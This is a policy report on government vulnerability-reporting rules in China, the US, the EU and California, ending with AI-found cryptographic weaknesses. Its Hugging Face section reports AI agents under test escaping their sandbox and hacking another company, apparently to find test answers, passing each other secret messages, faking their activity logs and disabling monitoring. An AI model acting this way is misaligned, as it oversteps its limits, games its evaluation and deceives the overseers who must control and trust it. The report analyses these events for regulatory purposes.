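The strongest sign that spies have used such a database predates the regulation. In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future found that CNNVD had probably delayed publishing serious flaws while the ministry's hackers exploited them. CNNVD's monthly reports from before November 2017 later disappeared from its website. CNNVD now also tracks AI products, and in April 2026 it warned of a surge in AI-related flaws, according to Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026).

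Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws, and said the regulation was "likely" the reason. Cary and Del Rosso point out that Microsoft had less than a year of data. The increase could also have come from better detection or from hackers finding more flaws on their own. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) goes further and states as fact that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. Its support is only partly independent, because the commission had heard testimony that February from Adam Kozy, a former FBI employee, and Cary and Del Rosso rely on the same testimony for their account of the ministry's long history of early access.

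Even a few days' advance knowledge of a flaw is useful to an attacker. Cary and Del Rosso cite an estimate that suppliers took nine days to patch a reported flaw in 2018 and 2019. With a two-day reporting deadline, the government would have known about the flaw for about a week before the patch appeared. They argue that this is too short for a government to do much for defence. An attacker can do more with a week, because someone who breaks in before the patch can stay inside after it. Coker (2026) reports in *Chinese Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* that, of the flaws exploited in the first half of 2026, 88 per cent were used within 48 hours of disclosure. That speed does not prove that anyone leaked the flaws, since a skilled hacker may need only a public advisory.

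### China's explanation and the effect on repairs

The regulation's stated aim is to standardise the discovery, reporting, repair and release of flaws and to prevent security risks, according to The Hacker News' *China's New Law Requires Vendors to Report Zero-Day Bugs to Government* (2021). The regulation also forbids any organisation or individual from using flaws to endanger network security. As worded, this ban could apply to a spy agency, but officials could argue that spying protects the nation's security. When Cary and Del Rosso asked CNCERT/CC for comment, it referred them to its page of press releases.

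Reporting does partly serve defense. MIIT's database for mobile apps has a team that helps companies fix vulnerabilities. If security firms can see the reports, they can also learn to detect attacks before a patch exists. Cary and Del Rosso consider this a significant advantage over the American system, but they could not confirm that the firms have access.

The ministry seems not to always pass reports to the people who could act on them. CNCERT/CC's public database of flaws in industrial equipment listed a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. One foreign manufacturer said it had reported flaws in its own products to MIIT but received no reports from others in return. The drop could also mean CNCERT/CC was waiting for patches before publishing. But if the ministry keeps reports from the manufacturer, a compulsory channel gives the government early warning without helping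 to get flaws fixed.

Chinese networks still install patches slowly despite the 48-hour reporting rule. In August 2026 an American security company used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. A week after the flaw became public, operators in the United States had patched more than a quarter of their exposed services, compared with only 4 per cent in China, according to InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026), which summarises an essay by the journalist Chang Che. Che blames a Chinese system that is better at collecting flaws than at repairing them. One flaw is too little evidence to prove this, and the gap may instead exist because many Chinese servers run old software.

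### How the United States decides what to keep

American agencies also use secret flaws to spy. An agency that finds a flaw is supposed to submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which agencies jointly decide whether to disclose it or keep it secret. The White House published the charter for this process in November 2017.

The agency submits the flaw to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends keeping or disclosing it. Other agencies have five business days to agree or object. If they cannot settle a dispute, it goes to a board drawn from ten departments and agencies, including the CIA and the departments of Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security. The board considers how widely people use the product, how easily others could find and exploit the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and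 military operations, and also considers relations with companies and allies. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government should tell the maker within seven business days where possible. If it decides to keep the flaw, it reconsiders the decision every year.

Agreements with foreign governments or private companies can exempt a flaw from the process. In 2016, before the White House published the charter, the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone that had belonged to one of the San Bernardino attackers. The agency then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

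Reports to CISA are protected because the process exempts flaws that outside researchers report for prompt disclosure. The charter also excludes the misuse of a product's available features. An agency could argue that a jailbreak is such misuse, since the user only types a request. It could then keep a useful jailbreak secret without having to justify that decision to anyone outside the agency.

The public can see little of this. In its first public count, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had reviewed in earlier years. The office did not say how many flaws the government kept secret. The American process has published criteria and a regular review, so from what is known it is more constrained than China's, but outsiders still have to trust officials to apply them.

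### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret is easier to defend if nobody else is likely to find it. Disclosing such a flaw would deprive a spy agency of a tool and protect few people, because criminals and foreign spies would be using different flaws. If others often find the same flaws, secrecy leaves the agency's own country exposed to attacks that it could have prevented. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often different parties find the same flaw and reached very different results.

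*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart, draws on more than 200 exploits that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. The flaws behind them stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the stockpile. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. It estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

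Part of the difference comes from where the flaws were. Many researchers search browsers for bounties, often with similar tools, so they tend to find the same flaws. A group that sells or uses exploits has reason to look where others don't, and to keep the flaws most likely to last. The studies also counted different events: RAND counted a flaw as found only when someone disclosed it publicly, while Herr and colleagues could count a second private report to the maker. Both would have missed a foreign spy agency that secretly found a flaw, so the true rates are probably higher.

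If an agency kept 50 flaws for a year, others would find about three of them at RAND's rate and eight to ten at the rate in *Taking Stock*. At the illustrative rate of r = 2 in the earlier formula, they would find about 43. AI has probably raised the rate for many flaws towards the higher end of this range. The PHP flaw may be an example, because attackers tried to exploit it after the researchers had told its developers but before the patch came out. They may have found it independently, but someone could also have leaked it.

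AI may also make the rate of rediscovery less steady. An agency with an unusually capable model could find flaws that nobody else can find for months. Once a model of similar ability is on sale, thousands of people could find them in a week. A yearly review would then be too slow, so the board would do better to review its stockpile whenever a much stronger model comes out.

As AI makes flaws easier to find, each one becomes less valuable to keep secret. The Chinese security firm 360 says its AI has found about 1,000 flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. An agency that can easily replace a flaw gives up less by disclosing it. But it also has less reason to protect any one flaw, and might use many of them before patches arrive. In that case, a compulsory reporting rule would still be useful to the agency, even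 if every flaw stayed secret for only a few days.

### Theft from a central store

In September 2015 Mozilla announced that someone had broken into Bugzilla, the database where it tracks flaws in Firefox. The intruder got in through the account of a user with special access, who had reused a password from another website that had been hacked. The intruder could read 185 non-public entries, including 53 about severe security flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of those flaws when the intruder saw them. It believed the intruder had used at least one of the other ten to attack Firefox users. One of the ten stayed unfixed for 335 days after the intruder could first have read about it.

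The intruder needed only to find one person with access and a weak password. A clearinghouse that gives access to several agencies and hundreds of companies has many more such people. Quick repair also matters, since most of the severe flaws in this case were of little use against up-to-date browsers. A clearinghouse that receives 5,000 reports a year holds about 1,230 unrepaired flaws at any time if repairs take 90 days, and about 410 if they take 30.

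Flaws that a government keeps secret can also leak. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained hacking tools from the NSA and published some of them in April 2017. One, called EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows that the agency had reportedly kept secret for more than five years. Microsoft had released a patch in March, reportedly after the NSA warned the company. Many organisations had still not installed the patch by May, when the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals.

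The NSA had chosen to keep that flaw, whereas a reporting channel holds flaws that people want repaired, but a thief can use either kind. Civilian agencies can be breached too. In January 2024, intruders used flaws in a product made by the software company Ivanti to get into a CISA system that held security information about chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had taken anything.

### Safeguards against misuse and theft

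Six safeguards would reduce one or both dangers. Versions of all of them exist, but mostly in different places.

| Safeguard | Main danger it reduces | Closest existing example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian recipient | Misuse | CISA's disclosure programme | The agency may share reports with spies |
| Written bar on offensive use | Misuse | The exemption for reports to CISA | An administration can change it without Congress |
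| Minimal storage | Theft | FLARE-AI, which keeps no central copy | Every recipient still has one |
| Encryption | Theft | Encrypted email to CERT/CC | Staff must decrypt a report to check it |
| Outside audit | Misuse | Annual reports to Congress on the equities process | The public sees few of the figures |
| Automatic release date | Misuse | Project Zero's deadlines | Publication can help attackers |

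China's system shows why sending reports to a civilian agency is not enough to prevent a state from exploiting them. MIIT is a civilian ministry, and the concern is what happens after it shares a report. Legal limits therefore have to bind every agency that receives the information. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act comes closest to this. While in force, it limits agencies' use of information that companies share under it, mainly to defence against cyber threats and certain criminal investigations. A stronger law would explicitly forbid using reports for intelligence collection or offensive hacking, and would cover jailbreaks as well as software flaws.

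Encryption works best for reports that staff have finished checking, because they still need ordinary access to new ones. The clearinghouse could split the key among, say, an agency, a university and an independent auditor, and require any two of them to unlock a file. One corrupt official or stolen password would not be enough to open the archive. No government channel is publicly known to work this way. The arrangement would slow the response to emergencies, so the clearinghouse would need people on call at two of the three bodies.

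An auditor could check the access records to find out who opened each report and whether that person had a defensive reason. This would catch careless misuse more easily than it would catch a spy who copied the details into another system. Auditors could also plant reports of invented flaws in software that they control. If someone later tried to exploit one of those flaws, the auditors would know that the information had leaked.

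Releasing reports automatically would stop an agency from holding them indefinitely. CISA may publish a flaw if the maker does not respond, but it does not have to. A law could instead require the government to tell the maker about every reported flaw at once, and to publish it by a fixed date unless an independent board recorded a reason for delay. If an unrepaired jailbreak helps someone build a weapon, the government should at first automatically release the details only to the other AI developers, and tell the public only that the flaw exists and which models it affects.

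## Mandatory reports to government in the European Union and California

Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software or connected devices in the European Union have had 24 hours to report any flaw that attackers are already using. China allows 48 hours, but its rule also covers flaws that nobody has exploited. Separate laws in the EU and California require AI developers to report certain incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said their law did not require a report of the break-in, and lawyers still disagree about whether the EU law did.

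### Exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act

The 24-hour deadline comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software. Under the act, a flaw is "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A flaw that a researcher finds in good faith does not count, however serious. For example, Mozilla would have had to report one of the 22 Firefox flaws that Anthropic's model found only if someone had used that flaw to attack Firefox users.

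The European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) sets the deadlines for these reports. Suppose the maker of an AI coding tool learns that criminals have used a flaw in the tool to steal customers' files. Within 24 hours, the company has to send an early warning, which need not contain much more than the product's name and the EU countries where the company sells it. Within 72 hours of learning of the attack, it has to describe the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what customers can do to protect themselves. Within 14 days of a fix being ready, it has to send a final report on how severe the flaw was, what the update changes and anything it knows about the attacker. It must also tell the affected users.

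Severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as an intruder slipping malicious code into an update, have the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines. For these, the final report is due within a month, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. A company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the act, filing a report does not in itself increase a company's liability, which should reassure lawyers who would otherwise advise against reporting.

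Companies file reports on an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) explains that the duty also applies to open-source software stewards (organisations that support open-source projects) to the extent that they help develop a product. Each report goes to ENISA and one national response team at the same time. For a company based in the EU, this is usually the team in the country where it makes most of its product security decisions. That team then passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is sold.

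The Commission published guidance on these duties in July 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a customer's complaint or a news story can start the 24-hour reporting period, and companies must report exploited flaws even in products they no longer support. They don't have to repair those products, so a report may be the only way for the authorities to learn that hospitals or factories should disconnect an old device.

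The act does not yet set a deadline for fixing flaws. From December 2027, makers will have to fix them "without delay" and run a coordinated disclosure policy. Until then, the maker of the coding tool could file its first two reports on time and leave the flaw open for months. The final report would not be due because there would be no fix.

Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was running by mid-September. ENISA does not appear to have published figures on its use since then, so it is too early to tell whether the rule has shortened repair times.

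### The objection to early reports

In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the act, more than 50 security experts objected to the 24-hour rule in an open letter. They warned that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a live list of unrepaired flaws, which spies could use and thieves could steal. They also warned that researchers might stop reporting flaws to companies that would have to tell a government. The experts wanted a ban on using the reports for surveillance or attacks. They also wanted companies to have 72 hours to report a flaw, starting only once they had an effective way to protect their users.

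Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline, but the final law addresses some of these concerns. It clarifies that companies do not have to report flaws found only through good-faith research. Under the European Commission's *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022), ENISA would have received every report first and passed it on to national teams. In the final law, a national team receives the report alongside ENISA and can hold back wider distribution.

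The national team may delay sharing a report for as long as strictly necessary on cybersecurity grounds, for example while the maker is preparing a fix under coordinated disclosure. It must give ENISA its reasons and say when it expects to share the report. ENISA itself receives only general information at first in the most exceptional cases, such as when the maker warns that spreading the details would create an imminent high risk. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, from cyberresilienceact.eu, describes a further EU regulation adopted under the act that sets more detailed conditions for delay.

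Early reporting is partly justified because attackers already have the flaw, so a warning can protect users more than secrecy would. But a leaked report could endanger many more people, for example if criminals obtained a flaw that a foreign spy agency had been using against a few dozen embassies. The early warning contains too little to help a thief much, but the 72-hour report describes the flaw and may well arrive before the patch.

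The power to delay also does not prevent misuse by the government that receives the report first. The final law omits the ban on offensive use the experts had asked for, and some national response teams work closely with intelligence agencies. The danger is smaller than in China because the EU collects only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so a spy agency would learn about fewer flaws, and defenders would often be looking for attacks that use them.

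### AI products under the act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers AI products in the same way as other software. A coding assistant that runs on a customer's computer is a product under the act, and so is a chatbot's phone app, together with the servers the app needs to work. A chatbot that people use only through a website is generally a service, which the act doesn't cover. The act also usually doesn't cover an open-weight model if its developer gives it away and makes no money from it.

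Even for products within the act's scope, the rule fits some AI-system flaws much better than others. If an attacker plants instructions in a web page and an AI assistant obeys them and sends out its user's emails, the attacker has used a flaw to get into someone else's data, and the assistant's maker would probably have to report it. If a user persuades the same assistant to explain how to make a nerve agent, the user has not broken into anyone's system. The maker could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report, even though the jailbreak may be much more dangerous than a leaked inbox.

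An earlier EU directive on network security also lets anyone voluntarily report a software flaw, anonymously if they wish, to a designated national team that acts as coordinator. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will provide for voluntary reports of flaws that nobody has exploited.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires reports about incidents and has no general duty to report flaws. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

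- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid, must report incidents to a national authority within 15 days of learning of them. The deadline is ten days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure. These duties will have little effect for some time because an amendment that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 postponed most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

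Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The AI Office could not enforce this duty until August 2026. It can demand information, fine a developer, and as a last resort have a model withdrawn from the European market.

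A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer that follows the code sends its first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. It sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

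The code's five-day limit covers cyberattacks and stolen model weights, but neither is on the act's list of serious incidents. A developer whose model hacked a company without causing serious harm could therefore argue that it owed no report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also notes that the act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

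Developers who follow the code send the AI Office a report on each model's serious risks and safeguards around the time of release, so the office has some information before anything goes wrong. These reports resemble the capability reports that O'Brien and colleagues proposed for the United States, but the AI Office has no matching duty to pass a biological warning to health agencies or companies that make DNA.

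In November 2025 the AI Office opened an encrypted online tool for whistleblowers. People with a professional connection to a model's developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language. They can remain anonymous, even while checking on progress and answering the AI Office's questions through the tool. Since August 2026 EU law has also protected people who report breaches of the act from retaliation at work, and a contract cannot remove that protection.

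An employee could use the tool to reveal that a developer had concealed a serious incident. It is less useful to an independent researcher who has found a new jailbreak, because the researcher may have no professional connection to the developer and no evidence that the developer broke the law. The AI Office might still read the report, but the tool is meant for enforcing the act, and the office has not promised to get jailbreaks fixed.

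### California's reporting portal

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which otherwise deals with earthquakes and wildfires. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
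- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that only the state attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

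Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. The public can report only critical safety incidents, which excludes most of what outside researchers find. For example, Barton-Cooper's jailbreak of xAI's model would not have qualified, because nobody had used the chemical weapon instructions to hurt anyone. The law also does not require Cal OES to forward a report to the developer, reply to the sender or check that the flaw is fixed.

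Large developers also use the portal to send Cal OES a summary, about every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they are using internally. Cal OES could therefore learn of a dangerous capability before the model is released. But the developer decides what the assessment covers, and the state receives only a summary.

Incident reports are exempt from public records laws, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. From 2027, Cal OES will publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. The summary must also leave out trade secrets and anything that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the statute's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. These limits should make companies less afraid to report, but they also make it hard for outsiders to find out whether any company has obeyed the law.

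As amended, New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law and will apply from January 2027. The main difference for reporting is that developers will have 72 hours instead of 15 days. Reports will go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. The models were supposed to stay in a closed environment whose only connection to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how they found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers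 to the test. According to Mission Local, the research group METR found that about 700 agents took part, and that agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own agents were. That week an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. It is unclear which authorities OpenAI contacted or when it first did so.

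Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The agency later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

OpenAI filed a serious-incident report under the EU AI Act, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). The report presumably concerned Hugging Face. It must have reached the Commission by 8 September, when Hennis wrote about it, but the exact date does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met the code's five-day limit for cyberattacks.

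A Commission spokesperson later confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report about a separate incident at RubyGems, a repository of software packages. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with OpenAI. OpenAI had thus filed a report about one incident and only talked to the regulator about the other, as one would expect when the reporting threshold is unclear.

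In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

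### Whether OpenAI had to report

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applied to the attack on Hugging Face. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the attack but that developers may not have to report future incidents. The act generally exempts research and testing on a model before its developer puts it on the market. OpenAI said the attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was already selling, and a more capable, unreleased model. If the unreleased model alone had escaped, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the act did not apply, although the harm to Hugging Face would have been the same.

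Even for a model on the market, a report would be required only if the attack counted as a serious incident. It didn't kill anyone or disrupt a power grid. The best argument for counting it is probably that breaking into a company's servers and production database seriously harmed the company's property or breached laws that protect people's data, but it was still unclear in July whether the intruders had taken any customer data.

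Cal OES's position is well supported for three of SB 53's four categories, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is harder to rule out, because faking activity logs looks like an attempt to deceive the developer's monitoring. The law excludes tests designed to provoke deception. KQED describes that exclusion as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Cal OES could still have decided that the deception did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, though reasonable people could disagree, given that several hundred agents had attacked another company together.

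OpenAI made another disclosure in October that may fit this category better. The company had found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The exclusion for tests may not apply, because these agents were doing work inside the company. If OpenAI reported this to Cal OES, the report would be confidential.

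The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty had not begun in July, and it might not have helped even if it had. People use Hugging Face mainly as an online service, and the act often doesn't cover online services. The package service at OpenAI may have run on another company's software, and that company would now have to report the flaw if a "malicious actor" had exploited it. It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a malicious actor when nobody at OpenAI wanted it to attack anything. If it doesn't, a software maker could leave a flaw unreported because an AI agent was the first to exploit it.

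### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena around 1 October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

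Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. Similar attacks allegedly hit OpenAI's internal systems and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

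The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. If they are accurate, the state needed a subpoena to learn of incidents that its reporting law had failed to reveal.

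Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also asking for $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. It said that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. According to Mission Local, the independent report's investigators agreed to look at only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and not to examine how well OpenAI had responded.

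### What the laws cover before anyone is harmed

| Law | Reports due before harm | Reports due afterwards | Deadline for first incident or flaw report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | None for flaws that nobody has exploited | Exploited flaws and severe incidents | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | None | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Risk reports under the code, but not each flaw | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
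| California's SB 53 | Summaries of internal risk assessments; some deception by models | Deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | 72 hours |

None of these laws generally requires a company to report a newly found jailbreak or an unexploited software flaw. They can speed up repair only after someone has exploited the flaw, by warning other possible victims and putting pressure on the maker. The Cyber Resilience Act is the most useful for this, because its reports arrive within a day or so and go to people whose job is to respond to attacks. A report to Cal OES could arrive two weeks later, and SB 53 gives that office no power to order a repair.

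Earlier reports might have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. If the law had required a report within 15 days, the state could have received one by mid-June, weeks before the July attack. Cal OES could have alerted other companies that host AI models and software, and they could have looked for similar intruders. But this assumes that OpenAI understood in May what it was seeing, and that someone at Cal OES would have known whom to warn.

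OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but now supports a stronger law. In August it asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). One expert suggested that this could also help OpenAI keep its lead, since smaller competitors would find the monitoring harder to afford. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack.

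California could close much of the gap by requiring developers to report near-misses, such as a model leaving its test environment or disabling its monitoring, even if no one is harmed. The number of reports should be manageable. Ten developers with 80 such cases each a year would send 800 reports, which is within the number that O'Brien and colleagues thought an office of 15 people could process. Cal OES would need technical staff who could recognise a weakness that other developers might share, and the authority to warn those developers before an agent exploited it again.

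## The cryptographic weaknesses reported to the US government in late 2026

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that researchers testing their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in mathematics that many products share, so no single supplier can repair them. Organisations have to replace the algorithms system by system, which usually takes years.

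The cryptography in question lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network, and it lets a computer check a digital signature, for example to confirm that an update came from Microsoft. Most systems use either RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, or elliptic curves, which rely on a different hard problem. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so NIST has published replacements known as post-quantum cryptography. The main ones are ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where it is very hard to find the grid point nearest to a given spot.

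### Anthropic's published lattice results

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, n, but far more slowly than 2^n. For n = 1,024, n^3 is 2^30, or about a billion, while n^(log₂ n) is 2^100 and 2^n is 2^1,024. These formulas illustrate the categories and do not give the number of steps in Anthropic's attack.

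The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards.

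The unpublished weaknesses affect older cryptography that is still in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, as saying they were "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers. An organisation that confuses the two might think the lattice attack caused the alarm and put off moving to lattice-based standards, which officials recommend as the repair.

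### From private reports to a public warning

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had been talking to the Trump administration since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

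The NSA then reportedly asked for a pause in AI cryptography research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, says all three companies complied. Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and Google's work came to a near standstill in November. VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company complied. The New York Times had reported on 3 December that the NSA made a request to OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal's summary of that report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), says the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it.

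In a public warning on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told them to find and remove several older methods, some of which protect ordinary websites. Eight companies, including Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, backed the advice that night. VandeHei writes that the NSA's warning came sooner than even the AI companies had expected.

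Many people found the messages hard to reconcile. Cryptocurrencies, which depend on digital signatures, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements that followed on 5 December as an attempt to calm things down. In a joint statement that day, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had found the weaknesses separately and reported them promptly, and that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or immediately threaten the public (Anthropic, 2026). They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exact discovery dates, and they did not announce a pause.

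In response to the reports, the NSA said on 8 December that it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs* (Barrett, 2026). *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the same day that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The NSA could have asked for a pause in this field and still believe that it is not slowing AI in general.

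### What outsiders still do not know

Neither the government nor the companies have named the affected algorithms. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said Cloudflare had been briefed. He advised people to assume the worst about anything using RSA or elliptic curves, but later backed off and told them to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, considers unclear.

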